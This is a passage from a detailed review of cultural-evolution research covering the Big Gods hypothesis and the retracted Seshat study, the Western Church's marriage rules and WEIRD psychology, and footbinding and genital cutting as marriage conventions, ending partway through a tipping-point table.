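Self-interest can also explain kindness to strangers. If a lasting partnership is worth ten times what the helper gives up, helping a stranger benefits the helper whenever the chance of meeting again is above 10%. Handley and Mathew object that people should then favour those who live nearby, and they found no clear sign of this. The strength of their objection depends on how well they separated physical from cultural distance.

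They consider a study of companies the most direct support for cultural group selection so far. It found that cooperation within firms rose when competition between firms increased. But this could also happen without selection between groups, if workers cooperated more because they feared for their jobs. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to follow the firms over time and see whether uncooperative ones closed or became more cooperative.

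## Moralizing gods and the retracted Seshat study

The best-known theory of how religions might compete as groups concerns moralizing gods, who watch how people treat one another and punish those who do wrong. Many other gods punish only people who neglect a sacrifice or break a taboo, or care mainly about one mountain or one garden. But most people today follow religions that teach that wrongdoing has supernatural consequences, imposed either by a god or, as with karma in Buddhism, by an impersonal force.

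The psychologist Ara Norenzayan and his colleagues argue that belief in moralizing gods helped strangers to cooperate. Suppose a trader can gain 10 by cheating a stranger, but other people will catch him 5% of the time and make him lose 100. His expected loss is 5, so he gains on average by cheating. If he also believes there is a 10% chance that a god will make him lose 100, his expected loss rises to 15 and he stays honest. A god who punishes also avoids the second-order free-rider problem, because no person has to give up anything to punish cheaters. On this account, groups with such gods could therefore trade, build and fight on a larger scale, and their beliefs spread with them, which is a form of cultural group selection.

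Researchers call this the Big Gods hypothesis. According to *Big Gods and big science* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022), early versions held that moralizing gods drove the first rise of large societies. Later versions treated them as one of several things that helped large societies consolidate and keep growing.

### Dice, coins and distant believers

In 2016 Benjamin Purzycki and colleagues tested part of the hypothesis with 591 people in eight societies. *Moralizing gods, impartiality and religious parochialism across 15 societies* (Lang, Purzycki and colleagues, 2019) added seven societies and a second game, for a total of 2,228 people. Participants included Hadza foragers, Turkana herders, Hindus in Mauritius and the villagers of Yasawa. At each site the researchers first asked roughly 20 people which gods and spirits mattered to them, and chose one that cared about how people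 treat each other. At most sites they also chose one that cared less about this. On Yasawa these were the Christian God and the ancestor spirits.

In the first game, a player sits alone with 30 coins, two cups and a two-coloured die. One cup belongs to the player and the other to an unknown person of the same religion in a distant village. For each coin, the player thinks of a cup and rolls the die. If one colour comes up, the coin goes into that cup, and otherwise it goes into the other cup. Cheating is easy because nobody else knows which cup the player had in mind. An honest player will usually put between 10 and 20 coins in each cup, so a single result can't prove that anyone cheated. But if hundreds of players average well below 15 coins for the stranger, some of them must have cheated.

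In another round, the stranger competed with someone from the player's village instead of with the player. The second game, the dictator game, had no die, and players divided 10 coins as they liked.

The researchers also asked four yes-or-no questions about whether the god watches and punishes people, and averaged the answers into a score from 0 to 1. The table compares people with the highest score to those with the lowest, after adjusting for age, household size, material insecurity and other differences.

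| Game | Distant believer competes with | Effect on the distant believer's share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die game | the player | odds of receiving each coin 26% higher | 6% to 49% |
| Die game | someone local | odds of receiving each coin 22% higher | 3% to 45% |
| Dictator game | the player | 1.25 more coins out of 10 | 0.25 to 2.24 |
| Dictator game | someone local | 0.89 more coins out of 10 | 0.07 to 1.70 |

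With a 26% rise in the odds, someone who would otherwise give the stranger 13 of the 30 coins would give only 14.7. But all four estimates are in the same direction, and the team had registered the prediction before analysing the data. Belief that the god rewards people did not predict sharing, and neither did belief that the less moral local god punishes them.

These findings are correlations, and people who trust distant strangers for other reasons may also prefer a god who treats everyone alike. To test causation, Lang and colleagues reminded some players of the moralizing god, for example by having them play inside a temple or on a cloth printed with religious images. These players gave distant believers no more than players without a reminder did, though they gave somewhat more than players reminded of the local god. The researchers think many players were already dividing the coins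 about evenly, and the labels on the cups mentioned religion, which may have reminded everybody. The experiment therefore gives the theory little support. Two research assistants at one site had made up data, and the team discarded the results of 72 participants.

The games with outsiders gave mixed results. In the die game, belief in a watchful god did not reliably affect how much players gave to someone of another religion. In the dictator game, believers gave outsiders about 1.2 coins more at their own expense, but the estimate was clearly above zero only when the analysis controlled for how close players felt to the other group. When players divided coins between a distant member of their own religion and an outsider, belief in a more punitive god was associated with giving more to the outsider at Christian sites and less elsewhere.

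It also isn't clear that the gods' moral concerns matter. Bendixen, Lightner and colleagues (2023), in *Gods are watching and so what?*, used data from the same 15 sites, where participants had listed in their own words what angers their god. People who named more moral offences, such as hurting others, did not reliably share more. This fits poorly with a theory about gods who care how people treat one another. Perhaps players who believe a god is watching expect punishment for cheating at dice even if they didn't think of cheating when listing what angers the god. Bendixen and colleagues also note that other field studies have produced conflicting results. One found no clear link between belief in supernatural punishment and charitable giving, while another found that the Ik of Uganda gave more to a needy neighbour after a reminder of such punishment.

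### Ten thousand years in a database

Games with living people can't show whether large societies or moralizing gods came first. Whitehouse, François and colleagues (2019), in *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history*, tried to answer this with Seshat, a database in which researchers turn historical and archaeological evidence into standard codes, century by century. They coded 414 societies from 30 regions over the past 10,000 years. They combined 51 measures, such as population, levels of government and writing, into one score for social complexity, from 0 for the simplest society to 1 for Qing China. Four more measures recorded whether people believed in supernatural punishment for wrongs against others.

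In 20 of the regions, such beliefs appeared before colonial rule. The earliest case was Egypt, where by about 2800 BC people believed that supernatural forces upheld *maat*, or order. In the 12 regions with complexity scores from both before and after moralizing gods appeared, complexity rose over five times faster before they appeared than after. In ten of these regions, the gods appeared within a century of the score passing 0.6, which corresponds to about a million people. Regular rituals led by religious authorities appeared an average of 1,100 years before the gods. Whitehouse and colleagues concluded that moralizing gods did not create large societies but might have helped hold empires together.

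Scientific American quoted the evolutionary researcher Russell Gray as saying the paper had done "substantial damage to the big gods hypothesis". Gray later joined the group that challenged the paper.

### What a blank entry means

Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021) examined the Seshat study's computer code in *Treatment of missing data determines conclusions regarding moralizing gods*. They report that 490 of the 801 entries on moralizing gods used in the analysis (61%) were originally "unknown". The code had changed all of them to "absent", a step the original paper did not mention. Only 12 entries recorded a known absence.

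The unknown entries came mostly from small societies without writing. Of 390 entries with a complexity score below 0.4, just eight, or 2%, contained any information about moralizing gods. Suppose that half of these societies had such gods and that evidence survived equally rarely whether they did or not. Then about 191 of the 382 blanks would stand for societies with moralizing gods, and the analysis would have counted none of them. A blank is proof of absence only if

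P(recorded | gods present) = 1

The assumption holds only if, whenever people held such beliefs, someone wrote them down, the text survived, scholars understood it and the database's coders found it. Evidence from living and recent peoples also makes the assumption doubtful. Beheim and colleagues cite a review of 18 hunter-gatherer societies, all of which had some belief in supernatural punishment for harming others in the band.

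A hypothetical region shows how much the results depend on missing data. The region acquires writing in the fifth century covered by the table, the same century in which it becomes much more complex.

| Century | Complexity score | Moralizing gods in the records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | unknown |
| 2 | 0.22 | unknown |
| 3 | 0.24 | unknown |
| 4 | 0.26 | unknown |
| 5 | 0.60 | present |
| 6 | 0.64 | present |
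| 7 | 0.68 | present |

An analyst who wants to know whether complexity grew faster before or after the gods must first decide when they arrived.

| Treatment of the unknown centuries | Gods arrive in century | Growth per century before | Growth per century after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All count as "absent" | 5 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| The belief is one century older than its first record | 4 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
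| Left out | can't be dated | none to measure | 0.04 |

The records are the same in both rows, but in the first the jump from 0.26 to 0.60 counts as growth before moralizing gods appeared, and in the second it counts as growth afterward. If the analyst leaves the blanks out, nothing is left to compare the later centuries with.

The real data showed the same pattern. In the 12 regions, complexity rose by 39% on average in the century before moralizing gods first appeared in the records, compared with about 7% per century over the preceding 700 years. When Beheim and colleagues moved every first appearance back by one century, the result reversed, and complexity rose almost twice as fast after the gods appeared as before. Only one region had a known absence of moralizing gods before their first known presence, and historians dispute that entry.

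Using only the known entries, the critics also estimated that moralizing gods probably appeared about 960 years before the first record of them. But 299 of the 311 known entries record moralizing gods as present, so a model fitted to them will tend to predict such gods almost everywhere. Both analyses rest on unsafe assumptions about societies without records. The original analysis in effect assumed that these societies had no moralizing gods, while the critics' model assumed that they resembled societies of similar complexity that did leave records, even though very few of the smallest societies did.

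### Gods who arrived with an army

Patrick Savage, one of the original team, answered an early version of the critique in Savage (2019), *Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods*. He pointed out that in six of the 12 regions, moralizing gods had come from a neighbouring complex society through conquest or the spread of a religion. Zoroastrianism came to what is now Pakistan with the Persian empire, so it makes no sense to assume that people there already believed in such gods a century earlier. For the other six regions, he found that dating the gods' appearance 100 years earlier reversed the result in none of them, and that it took a shift of 500 years to reverse it in three.

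This is a good objection to the one-century shift, but it also exposes a problem in the original study. The database gives the Deccan, in India, 20,000 people in 400 BC, 18 million a century later and 20,000 again a century after that. The region had not grown. An empire had ruled it for a while, and the researchers had assigned it the empire's population, complexity and gods. Its complexity score went from 0.31 to 0.88 and back, which the analysis counted as fast growth before the gods appeared and a collapse afterwards. When Beheim and colleagues removed the three such regions, growth was about twice as fast before the gods appeared as after, compared with five times in the original study. They also say that the six regions without conquest or missions give results compatible with their reversal, but Savage's figures contradict this.

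In conquered regions, moralizing gods and social complexity arrived together, so data recorded at one-century intervals can't show which came first. Growth in the complexity score also had to slow eventually, whatever people believed, because the score could not go above 1.

### The retraction and the new analyses

Retraction Watch (2021) reports that *Nature* took about 21 months to accept the critique, and that the original team then withdrew its paper. The team agreed that it should have marked entries as "absent" or "inferred absent" in the database, with reasons, instead of converting the blanks during the analysis, but maintained that its conclusions were still correct. Beheim said he had objected less to the conclusion than to the team's silence about how much data was missing.

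Whitehouse, François and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, repeated the test with corrected and more detailed data, and again found that the largest increases in complexity came before moralizing gods. In a companion study, *Explaining the Rise of Moralizing Religions*, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2021) replaced the single yes-or-no entry with ten. These recorded, for example, whether punishing wrongs between people was the gods' main concern, whether punishment was certain, and whether it applied to rulers. Seven of the ten made up a score that starts at 1 and halves for each absent feature, so a religion missing two scores 0.25.

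The researchers handled the blanks with an explicit rule. If records show that a feature was absent at some date, they assumed it had also been absent earlier, back to any conquest, migration or close contact that might have changed people's beliefs. They argue that culture otherwise changes slowly, and that moralizing beliefs rarely decline once people hold them. The rule is much better than treating every blank as an absence, because each inference starts from evidence about the same region and others can check it. But their evidence about declines comes mainly from societies that left records, so the rule still rests partly on a guess about those that didn't. They therefore also ran the analysis without the unknown entries.

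They then used each century's conditions to predict religion and complexity in the next, while allowing for the influence of neighbours and related cultures. They found no sign that moralizing religion drove complexity. Warfare, which they measured by the sophistication of weapons and the use of cavalry, seemed to drive both, as did productive farming. Cavalry began among the herding peoples of the Eurasian steppe. The researchers also set out to test an earlier proposal that herders are especially likely to believe in moral high gods because livestock is easy to steal and a shared god helps a group hold together.

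The role of farming can be interpreted another way. The psychologist Nicolas Baumard and his colleagues had argued that wealth came before moralizing gods, because people with a secure food supply put more value on self-control and cooperation. Crop yields are only a rough measure of how secure people felt.

Purzycki and others also criticised the new work, saying that the "inferred absent" entries did not rest on historical or ethnographic evidence and that a simulation showed the statistical method could not detect causes. Turchin and colleagues replied that the critics had overlooked more than 400 pages of published justification for the entries, and that the simulation made unrealistic assumptions. They also said that most of the other commentators broadly accepted their conclusions.

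Their account of warfare raises a difficulty that neither side has resolved. The usual reason for expecting war to favour moralizing religion is that such religion unites a group and so makes it more likely to win. States that adopted it should then have done better afterwards, yet the analysis showed no effect on complexity. Perhaps the religion helped states survive but not grow. A kingdom that fights off its rivals for 300 years may end the period no larger or more complex than it began.

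### Gods on the language tree

Another method doesn't need ancient written records. Linguists have reconstructed a detailed family tree of the Austronesian languages, which people speak from Madagascar to Easter Island. *Pulotu*, which describes a database of traditional Austronesian religions, explains how researchers place each culture on this tree and work out what its ancestors were probably like. If four closely related cultures all believe in punishing spirits but only two have powerful chiefs, the simplest history is that their common ancestor believed in the spirits and the chiefs came later. Researchers use a computer to compare many possible histories and estimate which order of events fits best.

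In *Broad supernatural punishment but not moralizing high gods* (2015), Watts, Greenhill and colleagues distinguished moralizing high gods, who created or rule the universe, from broad supernatural punishment, which also includes punishment by ancestors, spirits and impersonal forces. According to Nautilus' *Which comes first big cities or big gods*, 37 of the 96 cultures had broad supernatural punishment, 22 had high political complexity, and only six had moralizing high gods. Broad punishment tended to come before political complexity, but high gods did not. In his summary for This View of Life (2015), Watts wrote that these cultures "built big societies without Big Gods".

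This result favours a modified hypothesis in which belief in punishment matters regardless of the type of god. The evidence on high gods is thin, since only six cultures had them. The method also assumes that beliefs pass down with languages, but islanders could borrow a god from their neighbours without changing their language. According to *The uses and abuses of tree thinking in cultural evolution*, researchers have checked reconstructions of Austronesian political history against archaeology and found good agreement. There is no similar check for beliefs about punishment, which leave few archaeological traces.

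Researchers have since moved away from asking whether gods or states came first. Sheehan, Watts and colleagues (2022), in *Coevolution of religious and political authority in Austronesian societies*, found that the two kinds of authority evolved together. Many researchers now think that supernatural punishment is common in societies of all sizes. The range of the gods' concerns and the number of people whose behaviour they watch seem to grow with a society's size. The punisher need not be a god. *Witchcraft, Envy, and Norm Enforcement in Mauritius* extends the research to fear of witches, whose revenge needn't be moral. According to the paper, supernatural beliefs can enforce anything from cooperation with strangers to rules for dividing one kind of food.

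### Two kinds of evidence

The experiments and the databases seem to disagree because they test different claims. The experiments show that living people who believe in a watchful god are slightly fairer to distant members of their religion. They can't show that such beliefs built the first states, because nearly all the participants live under governments that already have police and courts, and many follow religions that large empires had spread before their ancestors converted. The databases record the order of events over thousands of years, but not how beliefs affected anyone's behaviour. If a religion made traders a little more honest, the effect on a state's complexity might be too small to detect alongside the effects of war and good harvests.

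Both could therefore be right if moralizing gods arrived late and then helped people in large societies deal with one another. The retracted study also suggested this, and it is close to the later version of the Big Gods hypothesis. The new Seshat analyses count against the earlier version, in which the gods came first, but less clearly against the later one, because a religion that only kept an empire from falling apart would not raise the empire's complexity score.

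The religions might also have spread without doing much for the societies that adopted them. The historian Alan Strathern, in a commentary printed just before the reply by Turchin and colleagues, pointed out that a promise of justice after death is hard to disprove. People may abandon a war god after a defeat, but belief in a god who judges people after death can survive many defeats. The belief would then last because of its own features, as bloodletting may have done. It would still lead a player who rolls a die in private to put a coin or two more in a stranger's cup.

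## The medieval Church's marriage rules and Western psychology

A religion can also change how people behave through its rules about marriage and the household, regardless of what its god punishes. Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues argued in *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation* (2019) that the Western Church, the branch of Christianity that became the Roman Catholic Church, changed Europeans' psychology in this way. Their co-author Joseph Henrich expanded the argument in *The WEIRDest People in the World* (2020). WEIRD stands for Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic. On average, people in such societies are more individualistic, more trusting of strangers, less conformist and less loyal to their own group than most of humanity.

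### From cousin marriage to trust in strangers

Farming peoples have usually organised their lives around relatives. Clans defend land together, several generations share a house, and cousins often marry, which strengthens the ties between branches of a family. People in such societies benefit from obeying elders, fitting in and favouring their own kin. Schulz and colleagues think that people who grow up there adapt their psychology to these demands.

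The Western Church gradually undermined these arrangements. In Henrich's earliest example, a synod in 305 forbade a widower to marry his late wife's sister. Around 600 Pope Gregory I prohibited marriage between first cousins, and early in the second millennium the ban reached sixth cousins. Few villagers could have obeyed the sixth-cousin rule. If every couple raises two children, a person has 4 first cousins and four times as many cousins at each further degree, which makes 4,096 sixth cousins and 5,460 cousins up to that degree. In an old village of a few hundred people, almost everyone would be a forbidden relative. In 1215 the Church cut the ban back to third cousins.

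The Church also opposed polygamy, legal adoption, remarriage and arranged marriage, and often required newly married couples to set up their own households. Many family lines died out for lack of a legitimate heir. By 1500, people in much of Europe lived in small households, each built around one married couple. Without a clan to rely on, they had to look for spouses, business partners and help among strangers. On this account, this life rewarded independence and treating everyone by the same rules, and later generations inherited these habits.

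### Measuring the Church, kinship and psychology

Schulz and colleagues measured Church exposure as the number of centuries before 1500 that a country's people had lived under the Western Church. They adjusted for later migration, so Australia is assigned most of Europe's centuries of exposure. They did the same for the Eastern Church, which became Orthodox Christianity. The Eastern Church shared some of the marriage rules but never adopted the broad ban on cousin marriage, and it enforced its rules less vigorously.

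Their kinship intensity index measures how strongly family institutions bind people together. It averages five features that ethnographers recorded in 1,291 populations, typically around 1900:

- a preference for marrying cousins
- marriage of one man to several wives
- several married generations in one household
- descent through only the father's or only the mother's side
- clans that live together, and villagers who marry within the village

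Their second measure was the rate of cousin marriage in the twentieth century. For Italy, Spain and France, the rates come from requests for the pope's permission to marry a cousin.

The 24 psychological outcomes cover individualism, conformity, and fairness and cooperation towards strangers. In one task, people say whether a rabbit goes with a carrot, which it eats, or with a dog, which is also an animal. In another, they say whether they would lie in court for a friend whose reckless driving killed a pedestrian. Other outcomes include blood donation rates and United Nations diplomats' unpaid parking tickets.

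### Countries, regions and the children of immigrants

To compare countries, the team combined 17 of the outcomes into one scale, which correlated at 0.63 with centuries under the Western Church. After they controlled for geography, another 500 years of exposure was associated with a shift of 0.80 to 1.15 standard deviations in outcomes such as the value people place on tradition and their trust in outsiders. Exposure to the Eastern Church showed no clear association, as one would expect if the ban on cousin marriage caused the shift.

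Countries also differ in wealth, government and much else, so the team next compared regions within the same European country, with survey answers from more than 200,000 people in 440 regions of 36 countries. They used the spread of bishoprics to date each region's exposure to the Church. Finally, they compared 13,000 to 15,000 people who lived in the same European countries but whose mothers came from different parts of the world. People in the same country share schools, laws and an economy, so differences linked to the mother's country probably reflect what families pass on.

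The table gives the difference, in standard deviations, that goes with 1,000 more years of exposure.

| | Western Church, by region of Europe | Western Church, by mother's country | Eastern Church, by mother's country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism and independence | +0.09 | +0.24 | +0.35 |
| Conformity and obedience | −0.15 | −0.29 | −0.53 |
| Trust in people generally | +0.12 | +0.20 | +0.25 (uncertain) |
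| Fairness in general | +0.12 | +0.16 | +0.02 (uncertain) |

The regional differences are in the predicted direction but small. Within Italy, the differences linked to kinship itself were larger. Places with twice the rate of cousin marriage donated about 8 fewer bags of blood per 1,000 people, where the average was 28.

In the last column, the Eastern Church's association with individualism and conformity among immigrants' children is larger than the Western Church's. This fits the theory poorly, because the Eastern Church had the weaker marriage rules. Both measures of Church exposure may partly reflect something else that families from Christian countries pass on. The link between kinship and psychology is better supported, because it also appeared, though estimated less precisely, among people whose mothers came from countries with almost no exposure to the Western Church.

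Evidence on cousin marriage within Europe depends heavily on Turkey, which the Western Church never controlled. Church exposure accounts for about 77% of the variation in cousin marriage across regions of Turkey, Spain, France and Italy, but only 41% without Turkey. The sociologist Fenggang Yang, reviewing Henrich's book, thought the link between cousin marriage and trust in strangers would disappear if Turkey were excluded.

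Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that they have no "decisive natural experiment" from history, so they can't establish the causal links beyond dispute. Instead, they chose their measures in advance and repeated the test at several levels.

### Why countries are not independent data points

In 1889 the anthropologist Edward Tylor compared marriage customs among some 350 peoples, and Francis Galton asked how many of those peoples had developed their customs independently. This difficulty is now called Galton's problem. For example, Spain, Mexico and Chile share a religion, a language and many family customs because Spaniards brought them across the Atlantic, so anyone who treats the three countries as independent evidence for a theory is partly counting the same evidence three times.

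The loss of information can be large. Suppose 150 countries belong to 15 families of ten, and the correlation between members of a family is 0.9. For estimating a worldwide average, they are worth only

150 / (1 + 9 × 0.9) ≈ 16.5

independent countries. A pattern that looks overwhelming with 150 cases may be unremarkable with 16.

In *WEIRD People and The Western Church*, Passmore and Watts reanalysed the link between Church exposure and kinship with a model that allowed nations with closely related languages to resemble one another because of shared ancestry. They assigned each of 148 nations its most widely spoken language and placed it on a family tree of the world's languages, which a computer had built by comparing words for 40 concepts.

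| Model | Change in kinship intensity per century under the Western Church | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No control for ancestry | −0.23 standard deviations | −0.27 to −0.18 |
| Control for ancestry | −0.06 standard deviations | −0.10 to −0.01 |

About 91% of the variation not explained by Church exposure followed the language tree. The reduced effect of exposure is still above zero and would add up to 0.6 standard deviations over a thousand years. But Passmore and Watts conclude that common ancestry explains most of the original association.

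Schulz and colleagues had also tried to deal with the problem by comparing countries within continents and widening their margins of error to allow for distance and cultural similarity. Widening the margins makes an estimate less certain without changing its size, whereas using the language tree changes the estimate itself.

In reply, Henrich (2022) argued in *Cognitive bugs, alternative models, and new data* that controlling for the language tree removes part of the Church's effect. The Church reached Kent, for example, and English speakers later took their language and their Church into Wales and Ireland. If Catholic peoples multiplied and spread their languages, controlling for language attributes some of the Church's effect to ancestry.

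He has a point, but the control may equally remove a real confound, since speakers of related languages may have had similar family structures before any of them became Christian. The model can't separate these cases. So 0.23 is probably too high, and 0.06 may be too low. The most useful comparisons are within a language family split between the two Churches, such as Slavic, where Poles and Croats were under Rome and Russians and Serbs were under Constantinople.

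Henrich adds that comparisons between countries are his weakest evidence and that his critics ignored the rest. His other evidence includes changes in language. Many European languages lost their separate words for different kinds of uncle and cousin. English and German also began to name relatives by marriage after members of the nuclear family, as in "sister-in-law", where "law" refers to Church law. Among the German dialects, only Yiddish kept the older words. This is suggestive, though Jewish communities differed from their neighbours in much more than marriage rules. Henrich also cites research by Augustin Bergeron in the Democratic Republic of Congo, which found that among members of the same ethnic group in the same city, those from villages nearer to old Christian missions had weaker kinship ties and a different moral psychology. This supports the mechanism but can't show when it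 operated in Europe.

### Did Europeans already live in small families?

If Europe had few clans to begin with, the Church could not have broken them up. Passmore and Watts suggest that its decrees may have followed changes already under way. They also note that the exposure measure counts only the years when a Christian ruler enforced the marriage rules, and rulers may have been more willing to enforce them where kinship ties were already weak.

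A rival account by le Bris and Gay, in *Distance to innovations, kinship intensity, and psychological traits*, draws on the French scholar Emmanuel Todd, who holds that the small family of parents and children is the oldest kind. In his view, more complicated families arose in a few early centres of farming and spread outwards. First the eldest son stayed with his parents, then all the sons did, and finally clans began to marry within themselves. Little of this reached Western Europe, at the far end of Eurasia. To test Todd's theory, le Bris and Gay measured each country's distance from the centres on its continent. For Eurasia, they averaged the distances to Baghdad and Xi'an.

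In analyses that included distance and Church exposure together, distance predicted kinship better, across countries and across 68 regions of France, Italy, Spain and Turkey. But within Europe, Church exposure predicted people's attitudes much better than distance did. If both results hold, the Church changed Europeans' psychology by some route other than cousin marriage. Distance is a crude measure, however, and it often stopped predicting kinship once the analysis included the date when farming began. Farming may have directly made families more complex.

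Historians object to the idea of a single Church that gave orders to Europe. In the magazine of the American Historical Association (2020), Brian Connolly, Hans Hummer and Sara McDougall wrote that no medieval institution had the power to cause such a change. They also wrote that the written evidence covers mostly nobles, who kept marrying their relatives. Cousin marriage was also widespread in Europe between 1750 and 1850, and Charles Darwin married his first cousin in 1839. A defender could answer that wealthy families married cousins to keep property together without rebuilding clans, but that answer weakens the case for using cousin marriage as a measure of clan life.

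Both sides have used Roman gravestones to estimate rates of cousin marriage before Christianity. Spouses with the same family name may be the children of two brothers, which is one of four kinds of first-cousin marriage. Henrich therefore discounted some matches as coincidence and multiplied the remaining share of couples by four. If 20% of couples match and 90% of those are cousins, the rate is 0.2 × 0.9 × 4 = 72%, his figure for Noricum, in modern Austria. But freed slaves took their former owner's name, so two people from one household could match without being related. If only a quarter of the matching couples are cousins, the rate is 20%. Henrich's other estimates range from 2.8% among soldiers in North Africa to 28.8% in northern Italy.

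DNA from graves gives evidence of cousin marriage that doesn't depend on names. In *Demography and life histories across the Roman frontier in Germany 400–700 ce* (2026), Blöcher, Vallini and colleagues published 258 ancient genomes, most of them from farming communities in southern Germany, and reconstructed family trees at two cemeteries, Altheim and Büttelborn. The child of first cousins inherits identical DNA from both parents over about a sixteenth of the genome, in long stretches. Such stretches were almost absent from these genomes, and no couple the researchers could test was as closely related as second cousins.

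They also identified 68 probable couples in which neither partner had children with anyone else. Only five people had children with more than one partner, and all five could have remarried after a partner's death. No widow had children with her husband's brother. Relatives' graves suggest small family units, but couples were not yet as independent as those of the later Middle Ages. Most women seem to have joined their husband's community, and one group of graves held five generations of related men.

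Blöcher and colleagues interpret the pattern as a continuation of Late Roman customs that Christianity reinforced. The historian Steffen Patzold says in *After Rome* (2026), Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's news release on the research, that the pattern closely matches written sources from late antiquity.

The finding puts the weakening of kinship in this part of Europe earlier than the theory predicts. Schulz and colleagues date the start of the Church's programme to around 500 and say it took effect gradually, and Church decrees became more frequent only in the seventh and eighth centuries. Farmers at Altheim were already avoiding marriage with relatives in the sixth. They may have been obeying the earliest Church councils, since some graves in the region contain Christian symbols by the end of the fifth century. But geneticists have found the same avoidance among Iron Age Britons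 and the Avars of central Europe, neither of whom were Christian, so Christian teaching isn't needed to explain it.

The theory could still be right in a modified form, in which the Church spread a Late Roman kind of family to places Rome had never ruled. According to Henrich, men in Ireland could have several wives until after the Norman conquest. Comparing genomes from Irish or Scandinavian cemeteries from before and after conversion would be a good test of this version.

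### Rice, wheat and the Kuba Kingdom

No ruler ever assigned peoples to Churches at random. In two studies of other institutions, researchers came closer to an experiment.

Rice paddies need shared irrigation and about twice the labour of wheat, so rice farmers depend more on their neighbours than wheat farmers do. In the 1950s the Chinese government founded two state farms 56 kilometres apart in the northern region of Ningxia, on land that few people had farmed. One farm could grow rice, but most of the other lay too high above the Yellow River to irrigate. Officials sent soldiers, citizens and urban youth to the two farms, apparently without regard to their backgrounds.

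Talhelm and Dong (2024), in *People quasi-randomly assigned to farm rice are more collectivistic*, tested 234 farmers there, more than 99% of whom came from wheat-growing provinces. When participants drew circles for themselves and their relatives, those on the rice farm enlarged their own circle less. The difference was about two-thirds as large as that between Britain and Japan. Rice farmers also favoured a friend over a stranger more strongly in stories about a business deal, a difference about half as large as that between Singapore and the United States. They were more likely to pair the rabbit with the carrot. When participants drew friends instead of relatives, the farms did not differ clearly.

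About a third of the rice farmers had been growing other crops that year because of a water shortage, and their answers were no different from the others'. The habits therefore seem to be shared by the community and not to depend on each person's recent work. They also formed within about a generation. This speed supports the idea that people adapt psychologically to the ties around them, but it makes it harder to see why the number of centuries a European region spent under the Church should matter so much.

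The study compared only two farms, so any other difference between them, such as an early director's style, could explain the results. Interviewing more farmers wouldn't rule this out. Comparisons between countries have the same problem on a larger scale.

Lowes, Nunn and colleagues (2017), in *The Evolution of Culture and Institutions*, accounted for shared ancestry by comparing peoples who had the same ancestors. An outsider named Shyaam founded the Kuba Kingdom early in the seventeenth century, in what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo. The kingdom had police, taxes, an army and courts with juries, and it expanded until it reached large rivers. The Lele, who lived across one of these rivers, descended from the same migrants as the central Kuba but stayed outside the kingdom.

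The researchers had 499 descendants of people from inside and just outside the kingdom play two games in which they could cheat unobserved. One resembled the die game that others have used to study belief in punishing gods, and the other let players steal cash. Descendants of the kingdom's subjects broke the rules more and stole more. The gap was wider between just the 61 central Kuba and the 44 Lele.

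They explain this with a model by the economist Guido Tabellini. Suppose parents lose 10 if their child grows up to cheat, and teaching the child honesty takes effort worth 5. If the courts would stop the child 20% of the time anyway, teaching saves 8 on average, which is more than the effort. If they would do so 80% of the time, it saves only 2, which is less. Good enforcement gives parents less reason to make children internalize the rule. Consistent with the model, Kuba parents considered obedience and rule-following less important to teach than other parents did, while the two groups did not clearly differ over imagination or originality.

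Across countries, by contrast, stronger institutions usually go with more rule-following. Lowes and colleagues suggest that peoples who already follow rules find it easier to build strong states. If so, the correlation across countries can be the opposite of the effect institutions have on the people living under them. Lowes and colleagues caution that they studied one kingdom and can't separate the effects of its courts from those of its police, taxes or army.

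## Footbinding, genital cutting and sudden changes of norms

Kuba parents may have stopped teaching honesty because the courts made it less useful. Parents elsewhere have kept up customs that injured their children, some while wishing the customs would end. Theorists call culture maladaptive when it lowers the survival or reproduction of the people who follow it. Footbinding in China and female genital cutting in parts of Africa are the best-studied examples of harmful customs, and researchers disagree about why they persisted.

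### A marriage convention

Chinese mothers usually began binding a daughter's feet when she was between five and eight. They bent the four smaller toes under the sole, forced the sole towards the heel and wrapped the foot tightly day and night, aiming for a foot about four inches long. Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, cites an estimate that one girl in ten died from binding. By 1835 footbinding affected 50% to 80% of women, depending on the place. Imperial bans in 1665 and 1847 failed. Yet in Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, the rate fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919. These figures presumably describe girls reaching the age for binding, since many women with bound feet in 1889 were still alive in 1919.

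Female genital cutting is any procedure that injures a girl's external genitals for non-medical reasons. The most severe form, infibulation, removes much of the tissue and closes the wound except for a small opening. It can cause haemorrhage, infection, infertility and death in childbirth. Mackie noticed that infibulation and footbinding had much in common. Where either custom existed, almost every family followed it, women carried it out, and parents said a daughter could not marry properly without it.

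Gerry Mackie traces footbinding and genital cutting to rulers who kept very large numbers of women and wanted to be sure of their fidelity. In his account, families just below the court adopted the practice so that their daughters could marry into it, and the families below them did the same to fill the places those daughters had left. The evidence for these origins is thin. For footbinding, it consists largely of a poem about a palace dancer and a later story about an emperor's favourite.

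Mackie's explanation of how the customs lasted doesn't depend on how they began. An ordinary farmer with one wife gained nothing from having her hobbled, but a family that stopped alone risked leaving its daughter unmarried. Mackie compares this to a theatre where the front row stands and everyone behind has to stand too. Everyone would be more comfortable sitting, but anyone who sits down alone can't see the stage.

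He cites a 1980 survey of 110 Somali university students who seem to have been in this position. About 60% of the women and 58% of the men thought genital cutting should end, yet 66% of the women and 50% of the men planned to have it done to their own daughters.

### Working out the tipping point

A tipping point is the share of people following a new norm above which the rest find it worthwhile to switch. In *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm*, Efferson, Vogt and colleagues give a simple model of the marriage convention that can be used to calculate the tipping point. Each family either follows the practice and wants a bride who has undergone it, or rejects it for daughters and brides alike. A family that follows the practice loses c, which includes the girl's pain and the danger to her health. Families meet at random to arrange marriages. If their customs differ, the match fails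 and each loses m.

If q is the share of families that have stopped, a family that continues expects to lose c + mq, and a family that stops expects to lose m(1 − q). Stopping is better when m(1 − q) is smaller than c + mq, which simplifies to

q > 1/2 − c/(2m)

With c = 2 and m = 10, the tipping point is 40%.

| Share of families that have stopped | Expected loss from continuing | Expected loss from stopping |
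|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 10 |
| 20% | 4 | 8 |
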